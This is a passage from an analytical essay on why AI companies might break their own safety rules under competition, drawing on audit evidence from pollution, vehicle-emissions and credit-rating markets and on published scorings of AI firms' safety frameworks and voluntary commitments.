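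The experiment suggests that a large private risk is not enough to make people careful when a rival is present. It can't show how much competition contributes, because every group had a rival. A setback hurt only the winner who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone. The players also had no rule or committee to overrule. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play versions of the game with two to five players. The effect of adding competitors varied between models. Some models could recall the rules but were poor at tracking the race or calculating payoffs, so these results are little help in predicting what a company would do.

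### What a delay costs

The decision looks simpler from inside one company. A profit-seeking company keeps a rule if

cost of delay ≤ chance of detection × penalty + other expected losses from the breach.

Suppose Halden's safety framework requires it to delay its launch while engineers repair the safeguards. The following assumptions are invented for the example and don't describe any real company:

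- Halden's revenue is $60 billion a year, or about $1.15 billion a week.
- Each week of delay loses it 5% of a week's revenue, about $58 million. The customers return once the new model is out.
- The repairs take eight weeks.
- Lost revenue counts in full as lost profit, although Halden would really save some running costs.
- A breach costs Halden nothing except the fine, and the fine is the legal maximum.
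- Halden cares only about the average outcome, so a 10% chance of losing $100 million is the same to it as losing $10 million for certain.

The delay then costs about $460 million. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation can't deter this breach even if detection is certain, because it equals the cost of about three hours of delay. Prosecutors would have to prove more than 460 separate violations for the fines to exceed the cost of the full delay. The European maximum fine, 3% of turnover, would be $1.8 billion, which deters the breach if the chance of detection is at least about 26% (460 divided by 1,800). If Halden expected a fine of only a third of that maximum, the chance would have to be at least about 77%.

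The 5% figure is the least certain, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Revenue lost per week of delay | Cost of eight weeks | Chance of detection needed for a $1.8 billion fine to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $92 million | 5% |
| 5% | $460 million | 26% |
| 10% | $920 million | 51% |
| 20% | $1.85 billion | More than 100%, so it can't deter |

A company with a long lead could be in the top row because its customers have nowhere better to go, so even lax enforcement would make it follow the rule. A company with close rivals could be in the bottom row under the same rule, regulator and penalty, and there even the largest possible fine is too small to deter it from breaking the rule. The percentages in the last column don't depend on the company's size, because the cost of the delay and the fine both grow in proportion to revenue.

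The leading companies seem to have close rivals. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single capability index. In 2026 it reported that GPT-4 had led the index for 352 days from March 2023. The seventeen models that led after it, up to June 2026, held the top place for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days. An eight-week delay is therefore longer than the typical time at the top.

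That comparison somewhat exaggerates how fast companies overtake one another. Epoch AI counted models rather than companies, so it treated OpenAI's o1 passing OpenAI's o1-mini as a change of leader. Epoch AI also counted differences too small to be statistically reliable. A company that loses first place on an index doesn't necessarily lose customers, who may care more about price or be reluctant to switch.

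The closest rivals are also in the same country. Epoch AI separately found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had been American, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months and always by at least four. If a rule delayed all the American developers by the same eight weeks, they would probably still be ahead of the Chinese ones, and Halden's customers would have few better models to switch to. Halden's cost of delay would then be nearer the top row than the bottom, which is partly why agreements among competitors are appealing.

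### What a profit calculation leaves out

The example assumes that a breach costs nothing beyond the fine, which is surely too pessimistic. Halden would keep the rule even without a fine if it expected a breach to cost $460 million, less than 1% of its annual revenue, in other ways. A public scandal could easily cost that much. Business customers might cancel contracts, insurers might raise their prices, and a regulator could order Halden to withdraw the model, in which case it would lose the launch anyway.

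Askell and colleagues discuss several of these pressures. Buyers who prefer safe products will pay more for them, so some safety work increases sales and shouldn't count as a cost. This incentive is strongest for faults that buyers can see, such as leaks of their data, and very weak for dangerous capabilities that few of them will ever test. Reputation has a similar weakness, because a company that breaks a rule doesn't harm its reputation if nobody finds out.

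Liability adds to the expected cost of a breach, but a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose breaking the rule creates a one-in-10,000 chance of an accident that does $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million, which is more than the delay costs. But if Halden is worth $500 billion, its own expected loss is at most $50 million, and the breach still pays. Liability therefore works least well for the extreme accidents that safety frameworks are mainly meant to prevent.

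The value of being first is also uncertain. Askell and colleagues cite research suggesting that latecomers often do better than pioneers because they can copy the pioneers' work and learn from their mistakes. They add that AI development may have no finishing line, in which case a company that loses the lead in June could regain it in August. In either case, a company would lose less by delaying than it would in a winner-takes-all race. Delay can also improve safety more than some models assume. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), for instance, treats the pace of safety improvement as fixed, but acknowledges that players might be able to speed it up by investing in research.

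People at these companies also care about things other than profit. Askell and colleagues think such motives usually favour responsible development, and they describe treating companies as pure profit-seekers as a kind of worst case. They warn that the assumption could be self-fulfilling if companies believed it about each other. Staff values can also affect profit. If a breach led a dozen senior researchers to resign, Halden might lose more time than it had gained by launching early.

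Finally, the inequality treats Halden as a single decision-maker, but its safety committee exists so that someone other than the chief executive can decide. When keeping the rule is profitable, the chief executive has reason to keep it even without a committee. The committee's powers matter most when breaking the rule would be more profitable, as it would for a company in the bottom row of the table. Members who own a lot of Halden's shares would lose money if the launch were delayed, while members with no stake in the launch could refuse it without losing money, provided that the managers couldn't overrule or replace them.

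## Experiments and statistics from other industries

Halden's committee could refuse a launch more freely if the managers could not replace its members. Nobody has tested this in an AI company, but economists have tested something similar in factories, where they can use a second measurement to check whether an overseer told the truth.

Some of the studies below concern institutional conditions, mainly who selects, pays and checks the overseer. Others concern competitive pressure, either on the regulated company, as in a race between AI developers, or on the overseer, who may lose customers by being strict. Most of the good evidence about competition concerns pressure on overseers.

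### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The rules are strict on paper. An audit firm can't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certification for an inaccurate report. A plant that submits no audit risks closure.

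*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering all 473 eligible plants around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half the plants at random and changed four things for them:

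- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees per audit, depending on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

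The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also took readings at a sample of these plants, which showed how honest the ordinary audits were. The approximate shares of readings above the legal limit, worked out from the paper's estimates, were:

| | In the engineers' readings | In the auditors' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary audits | 44% | 16% |
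| Reformed audits | 39% | 33% |

A regulator who relied on the ordinary audits would have seen only about a third of the violations. The auditors tended to report pollution just below the limit. For airborne particles, they placed 73% of the ordinary plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. The auditors reported narrow passes even for some plants that were well below the limit, probably because making up a reading costs less than taking one.

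The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm's reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance for plants in the reformed group. The reform therefore didn't work by attracting more honest auditors.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose only from 57% to 60%, which could easily be due to chance.

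Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the penalties plants expected. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases when a plant was less than one and a half times over a limit, but in more than 70% when a plant was more than ten times over. An honest audit was therefore a much greater threat to the worst polluters than to other plants.

The effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on honesty. It depends partly on a few ordinary plants with extremely high readings, and capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They also acknowledge that two years may have been too short for the engineers to start colluding with the auditors, and that such collusion would weaken the reform.

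### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. Two comparisons that weren't randomised give some clues. The pollution levels that the reformed auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. There was also tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately at ordinary plants when the engineers had recently checked one of their clients.

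Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the package depended on the others. With a higher fee alone, auditors could take the money without doing better audits. Repeat measurements would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still win business. Assigning auditors at random wouldn't help much if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements. This explanation of why the package worked is plausible, but the trial did not establish it.

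Of the four conditions of control, the reform mainly changed independence. Auditors could already enter the plants, and the regulator could already close them, but it rarely used its powers in response to audits because it didn't believe them. Better information can therefore make existing authority more useful, but Gujarat's regulator had real authority to begin with. In the year before the trial, about one plant in ten had its utilities disconnected at least once.

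### Overseers who compete for customers

New York State's vehicle emissions tests had some of the Gujarat reform's features but lacked the most important one, because drivers chose which station tested their car. The state fixed the price of a test, licensed the stations and audited them nearly 7,000 times in 2010, sometimes undercover. It revoked 66 licences that year and suspended another 109. But a driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the station the next year, and stations had a lot to lose because they also sold repairs.

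*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so one more rival turned about one failure in a hundred into a pass. The result was similar after adjusting for mileage, neighbourhood, and the car's age, make and model.

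Stations aren't located at random, so crowded areas could differ in some other way. For example, mechanics there might learn from each other and get better at legitimate repairs. Two comparisons make such explanations less likely. At 442 stations that tested only their owners' fleets, and so had no customers to lose, pass rates didn't rise with the number of neighbouring stations. Competition also had little effect on cars from model year 2001 onwards, which faced a stricter test that was harder to fake. Better repairs should have raised pass rates for those cars too.

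The effect of one more nearby rival is small compared with the likely amount of cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite studies from California, Mexico and New York, mostly of an older kind of test, which estimated that stations fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed. Counting only rivals within 0.2 miles probably understates the pressure from competition, since a driver can easily go half a mile, but even a station with no rivals nearby had reasons to please its customers.

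A stricter standard doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when a state tightened its vehicle emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the new rule took effect. If inspectors can adjust the results, a lower limit may change the recorded emissions more than the actual emissions.

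New York's experience suggests that a fixed price and government checks aren't enough while customers can still choose a lenient inspector. The Gujarat reform took that choice away. Comparing American car inspections with Indian factory audits isn't a clean test, but it gives some support to the argument that the parts of the reform depended on one another.

Credit ratings complicate this account. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's judge how likely a company is to default on its debts, and earn most of their money from the companies they rate. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines what happened when a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In a typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others.

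Where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave more favourable ratings, and Standard & Poor's ratings became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, when Fitch's share was low, companies with a poor rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with a good one, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

Both of the older agencies rated essentially all publicly issued, taxable American corporate bonds whether or not the company paid, so a company couldn't escape a bad rating by dropping one of them. Becker and Milbourn therefore doubt that companies shopping for favourable ratings caused the decline, and think the agencies had less reason to protect their reputations. Accurate ratings cost an agency money now and bring in business later, so an agency that expects to lose some of that business to a rival has less reason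 to invest in accuracy. If that is right, taking away the customer's choice of overseer may not be enough to keep ratings accurate when the overseer still depends on the customer's money.

They tried in several ways to rule out other explanations. Fitch's growth wasn't related to industry profits or the demand for debt, and accounting data predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong, so those industries weren't just harder to judge. Still, their result is best treated as disputed. A later paper, *Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?*, cites a re-examination of Fitch's effect in the same bond market.

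Competition among overseers can also improve accuracy. Becker and Milbourn mention research in which it improved stock analysts' work. Investors who use the analysts' recommendations pay for them indirectly, and short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong. Another study found that ratings of insurance companies improved when a second agency entered the market. The effect of competition seems to depend on who pays the overseer and how quickly mistakes are discovered.

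### Pressure on the regulated company

The evidence above doesn't show what happens inside a company that is racing its rivals. The most direct evidence comes from the car industry, after Volkswagen was caught using devices that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that combined measurements of actual emissions with data on the strictness of standards, prices and the number of similar cars a buyer could choose. Cheating was more common where competition was fiercer. This fits the models of competition, but competition wasn't randomly assigned, so carmakers in crowded markets may differ in other ways that explain the cheating.

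A company can make a promise and then quietly do nothing. In 1989, five years after a deadly chemical accident, the American chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme to improve safety and environmental performance and repair its public image. The programme had codes of practice but no explicit sanctions for members who ignored them. Supporters of such programmes expected pressure from peers and the trade association to make companies improve, while critics expected some companies to benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

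King and Lenox tested the two predictions in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, and the evidence favoured the critics. They concluded that opportunism can overcome even the pressure a powerful industry association puts on its members, and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. In a later review, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) points out that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. A company that cuts corners therefore saves the full cost of the precautions but suffers only part of the damage to the industry's reputation.

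By 2002, the chemical industry had responded by replacing its codes with a new management system and adding a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. This is King's account of his own influence, and it doesn't show how much pollution fell. He thinks successful programmes need clear and impartial checks and some form of coercion, such as pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation.

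Self-regulation worked better in a US Environmental Protection Agency programme in which facilities committed to police themselves. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) reports a study by Michael Toffel and Jodi Short, who found that these facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, even though regulators were scrutinising them less. This is one of the clearer cases in which a formal compliance programme was associated with better results, but only facilities that already had clean records improved. The researchers found no evidence of improvement at facilities with a history of problems, which were presumably the ones regulators most wanted to change.

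The same two researchers, Short and Toffel, reached a similar conclusion in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), a later study of when organisations keep their promises to regulate themselves. Organisations with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through, and surveillance by regulators made follow-through more likely. They concluded that self-regulation can usefully draw on an organisation's own sense of what is right, but can't replace enforcement that deters violations.

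In AI, a voluntary safety framework may work best at the companies that need it least. If Halden has always taken safety seriously, its framework may help its staff do what they already wanted to do. A reckless competitor could publish the same framework and change nothing. Averaging the two companies would make the framework look moderately effective, understating its effect at Halden and overstating it at the competitor.

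### How much carries over to AI

The conflict of interest carries over to AI most easily. If Halden hires an outside tester and decides whether to renew the contract, the tester has the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues believed that all markets for third-party audits had this problem, and in every such market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. They also warned that their results might not apply to other industries, and AI differs from the industries they studied in ways that affect both the problem and the reform.

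Only a few companies develop the most capable models. Gujarat had several hundred plants and a few dozen audit firms, so an auditor who lost one client could find another. A specialist in testing AI models might have three clients in the world, so the threat of losing one would be more serious. But an auditor in a small market also has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge this benefit of concentration, but say recent American history shows that it isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

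The small number of companies also makes it hard to repeat the experiment. Suppose a regulator took the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues found with published frameworks and gave six of them independently assigned auditors. Even if the reform had no effect, two misleading reports would both come from the other six companies about 23% of the time, so a result that looked like a complete success could be due to chance. A regulator could learn more by comparing individual tests, as the Gujarat researchers compared individual readings, although tests from the same company would tend to share the same faults.

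Measurement is probably the biggest obstacle. The engineers in Gujarat could return to the same outlet with the same equipment and compare two numbers, but attack results are harder to compare. Suppose the true success rate is 7.5%, as in Halden's three successful attacks in forty, and every attempt is independent. An honest second team making forty attempts would still report one success or none about 19% of the time, so a low figure wouldn't prove that anyone had been lenient. More attempts would reduce the role of luck, but the teams might also differ in skill or disagree about what counts as serious help with a weapon.

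Reported test results are easier to check for AI models than for factories. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a company can save an exact copy of a model, and an independent team could rerun the original tests on it months later. The team could catch invented or selectively reported numbers, which were much of the problem in Gujarat, but it couldn't settle whether the company had chosen the right tests.

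Because the potential harm is rare and severe, assessing AI is more like rating credit than testing emissions. Agencies often rate a corporate bond ten or twenty years before it matures, so a careless rating can go unnoticed for a long time. An assessor who wrongly approves a dangerous model may likewise be found out only after a disaster, or never. Reputation is therefore a weak incentive in both cases. If companies pay their assessors, encouraging more assessors to enter the market could reduce the quality of assessments, though the evidence from credit ratings is too disputed to support a firm prediction. Unlike AI catastrophes, bond defaults are also common enough for researchers to count them afterwards.

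The speed of AI development creates a conflict between access and independence. An assessor may need months to learn how a company trains and tests its models, and by then the company may have released another one. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors should stay longer than a year with each client where the work is complex and takes time to learn. A longer stay would help an AI assessor keep up with new models, but it would also give the assessor more time to befriend the staff and perhaps to start hoping for a job at the company.

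Even an honest and competent assessment changes little if the company doesn't fear the consequences of a bad result. Gujarat's dirtiest plants reduced their pollution under a regulator that had often cut off other plants' electricity and water. The European Commission's enforcement powers are too new for it to have built a comparable record. If AI companies expect the Commission to treat small breaches as leniently as Gujarat's regulator did, better audits will mainly affect companies with large breaches.

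## Audits of AI companies' written rules and conduct

The engineers in Gujarat could visit a factory unannounced and measure its pollution. Outside auditors of AI companies usually have to rely on what the companies publish, such as safety frameworks, test reports and answers to questionnaires. Some grade how the rules are written. Others look for evidence that a company kept a promise or obeyed a law, which is much harder.

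### What the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues did their study for SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. They scored the twelve published safety frameworks on 65 criteria. These came from an earlier proposal, partly by the same researchers, to adapt risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 50% if it covers the point in moderate detail but leaves important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Firm promises score higher than statements of what a company "may" do. The criteria fall into four areas, each worth a quarter of the total. The table shows the overall scores and two of the four areas.

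| Company | Overall | Analysing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |
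| Median | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 39% | 75% |

These percentages are scores against a demanding standard, so 18% doesn't mean that a company takes 18% of the precautions it should. The last row is more informative because it shows that a company that copied the best wording in the industry on every criterion would score three times the median, but still barely more than 50%.

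The gap between the median and the best available wording is widest in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could copy board risk committees and internal audit from banks or airlines but mostly haven't, whereas good methods for analysing AI risks may not exist yet. If they are right, most companies have left out the provisions that would give someone the power to stop a release, even though these are among the easiest to write.

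The 54% figure warrants some caution. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses, and G42 sets the top score on several criteria. For example, it got 90% for having a management risk committee, while the next best company got 25%. Also, 16 of the 65 top scores belong to companies outside the five leading developers. Those companies may find it easier to make strict promises because they are less likely to build a model that would test those promises.

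### Who decides, and by what measure

At Halden, nobody had written down how many successful attacks on the safeguards were too many. Real frameworks have the same gap, and no company scored above 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a rule that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round the safeguards may succeed. Halden's three in forty, or 7.5%, would fail it. Most thresholds for dangerous capabilities are no more precise, and use terms like "meaningful uplift" without defining how much is meaningful.

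Some companies also reserve the right to do nothing once a model crosses a threshold. Under xAI's framework, the company "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". xAI would decide whether the risk was justifiable, and could keep the system running even if it wasn't. This commitment to halt development still tied with three others for the highest score, 50%.

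Most companies describe fairly well how they decide whether to release a model, and ten of the twelve scored at least 50% on this. They are less clear about who can block a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group scored 90% as an advisory committee, yet the company's leadership can make decisions without it. A committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports, and the full board can reverse a decision, so on paper the board has authority and access, two of the four conditions of control. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Stelling and colleagues scored, the chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three councils, including its AGI Safety Council, but the third version mentions only an "appropriate governance function" and does not say who that is.

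Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero for internal audit. Commitments to outside checks are more common but often narrow. For instance, Anthropic promised a review of its compliance about once a year, but limited it to whether staff followed the procedures. All twelve scored zero on whether they promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. An evaluator who found something embarrassing would have to rely on the company's goodwill, or on a contract the public can't see, to publish it.

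Several frameworks judge a model by comparison with what competitors offer. Meta's threshold for halting development applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent ones, though it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. Such clauses have a sensible rationale, because if people can already get dangerous help elsewhere, withholding one more model does little to protect the public and loses the careful company customers.

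Safety standards defined relative to competitors' models can loosen considerably without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose every company may release a model up to 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous one on the market. After ten releases that each use the full allowance, the most dangerous model is about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original (1.1^10). Competitive pressure usually gives companies a reason to break their rules, but here it loosens the rules themselves, because each release raises the limit for the next.

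Companies can also loosen the wording of their frameworks from one version to the next. xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs while Stelling and colleagues were working. In its February 2025 draft, xAI said it would notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but by August it said only that it "may" do so. xAI also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI research, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate, but removed the example and the dates.

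Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such edits may reflect what a company has learned, or may leave its internal practice unchanged. Outsiders can't tell which without published reasons. xAI's edits look particularly bad. Its February draft contained specific capability thresholds, Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking when xAI released it in July, and the final framework in August no longer included them. However, the draft was not binding, and outsiders can't infer xAI's reasons from the dates alone.

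### How far documents reflect practice

Stelling and colleagues warn that their scores may be too low for a careful company that writes little down and too high for a careless one with a good drafter. As an example of the second problem, they cite xAI, whose framework promised to share evaluation results. The company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

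Their criteria also check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. Halden could score well for a precise danger threshold that is far too high, or for promising an outside audit by a firm that knows nothing about biology. A low score is easier to interpret, because it means that outsiders can't use the document to predict what the company will do or to show afterwards that it did something else.

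SB 53 may make future scores harder to interpret. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to limit its risk of fines by deleting specific promises that its staff intend to keep anyway. Its score would then fall even though its conduct stayed the same.

### Nine companies graded by a panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the summer edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six domains. The evidence includes safety tests, whistleblowing policies, lawsuits and news reports. The institute also sent each company a questionnaire, and five answered.

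Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew about. They judged against absolute standards, so the best company didn't automatically get an A, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, using a scale on which an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Governance | Existential safety |
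|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's preparation for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. The letter grades exaggerate some differences. OpenAI scored 0.02 points below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute calls the grade a C+ in one place. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed.

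The experts reached similar conclusions to Stelling and colleagues about the frameworks. They criticised vague thresholds, the power of OpenAI's leadership to override its advisory group, and the lack of a clear decision-maker at Google DeepMind. They also objected that four companies had weakened their pause commitments. This confirmation is only partly independent, because the institute's own panel did the grading but the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for this domain.

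The index adds most where it compares a company's policy with its conduct, which a study of documents alone would not record. Meta's whistleblowing policy got reasonable marks, but the experts marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that stops someone from criticising the company.

The questionnaire also produced some evidence about time, one of the four conditions of control. OpenAI indicated that outside testing finished only after its staff had been using a model widely for a while. Testers who finish that late can still influence a public launch, but not the risks of internal use during the preceding weeks. OpenAI was the only company to disclose this timing, and the others may do no better, so companies that answer such questions honestly risk looking worse than those that ignore them.

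### Objections to the grades

The institute acknowledges that it relies mainly on public information and can't verify what companies say. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its experts share that concern. A different panel might have given higher scores, particularly on existential safety. But removing that domain would raise Anthropic's score only to about 2.9 and leave the top three in the same order.

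Mistral, the French company in last place, told Axios that the index's method penalises companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. It said that the businesses using its models choose their own safety controls and that outsiders can examine the models. It added that it is also risky to let a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone.

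This complaint is fair for some of the indicators. For example, one covers whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards by retraining the model, which a company can hardly do once it has released the whole model. Open release also gives independent researchers better access than most closed companies offer.

The objection doesn't explain the rest of Mistral's grades. A company can publish a safety framework and a whistleblowing policy however it releases its models. Mistral promised a framework at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, but Stelling and colleagues list it among the signatories that never published one. The case for testing before release is also stronger with open weights, because a company can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

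### Promises to the White House

In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether the companies had kept them. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

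The average score was 53%. OpenAI got the most points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%), while Apple got the fewest (13%). The averages for each commitment also varied widely:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Do research on risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
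| Test models by attacking them | 35% |
| Help to address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders for reporting weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights from theft | 23% |

The top score is inflated. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, so they had nothing to label and received full marks. The other half averaged about 84%.

The lowest score, for protecting model weights, is uncertain for a different reason. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. The industry average is 23% in the paper's table but 17% in its summary. The whole six-point difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks on the three indicators in the table but is listed in the text among the companies with zero.

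Even a correct score of zero wouldn't show that a company leaves its weights unprotected. Suppose that 60% of companies protect their weights properly, but only a third of those publish anything about it. A search of public documents would find evidence of protection at 20% of companies, the same result as if only 20% protected their weights and all of them said so. Companies may also be prudent to publish nothing, since a detailed account of their security measures could help a thief.

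Wang and colleagues recognise this problem. They defend their method by arguing that the companies made their promises publicly, that most of them claim to support transparency, and that they could disclose more without harming their interests. These are good reasons to criticise a company for its silence, but they don't show that the company broke its promise.

A missing document is much stronger evidence of a breach for public reporting than for the other commitments, because the companies promised to publish. Only five of the sixteen companies got the point for reporting their safety evaluations, though the searchers may have overlooked some reports. The commitments also covered only new models that surpassed the industry frontier, for the first signatories, or the company's own best model, for the later ones, so some companies may not have released any models that counted.

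One indicator, whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, bears closely on the question of control. To get the point, a company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection did so. Other companies may well have powerful safety teams, but they hadn't published enough to show it.

The study also can't show that the commitments changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The members might take the commitments more seriously, but they are also mostly large companies that publish a lot, and they might have scored just as well without the White House commitments.

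### When a company decides whether the law applies

A law that requires publication should be easier to check than a promise. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, under which an employer that uses an automated tool to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor test it for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents from 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

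The low numbers may not reflect widespread disobedience. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several doesn't have to publish anything. Outsiders can't see how recruiters weigh a score, so the employer in effect decides whether the law applies to it. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell from a missing report whether the employer broke the law.

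The same discretion makes the published audits hard to interpret. Auditors divide each group's selection rate by the highest group selection rate, and a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Nearly all the audits that the students found had ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have concluded that they didn't have to publish.

Officials with access to more than a company's website can find more violations, but only if they look closely. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for enforcing the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. A regulator's record of few violations may therefore reflect weak enforcement more than good compliance.

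California and the European Union have partly avoided this problem. Their laws determine which AI developers are covered mainly by computing power and, in California, revenue, which leave less room for interpretation than a recruiter's reasoning. But a developer still usually decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold in its framework, and so whether its strictest safeguards apply.

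### A complaint under SB 53

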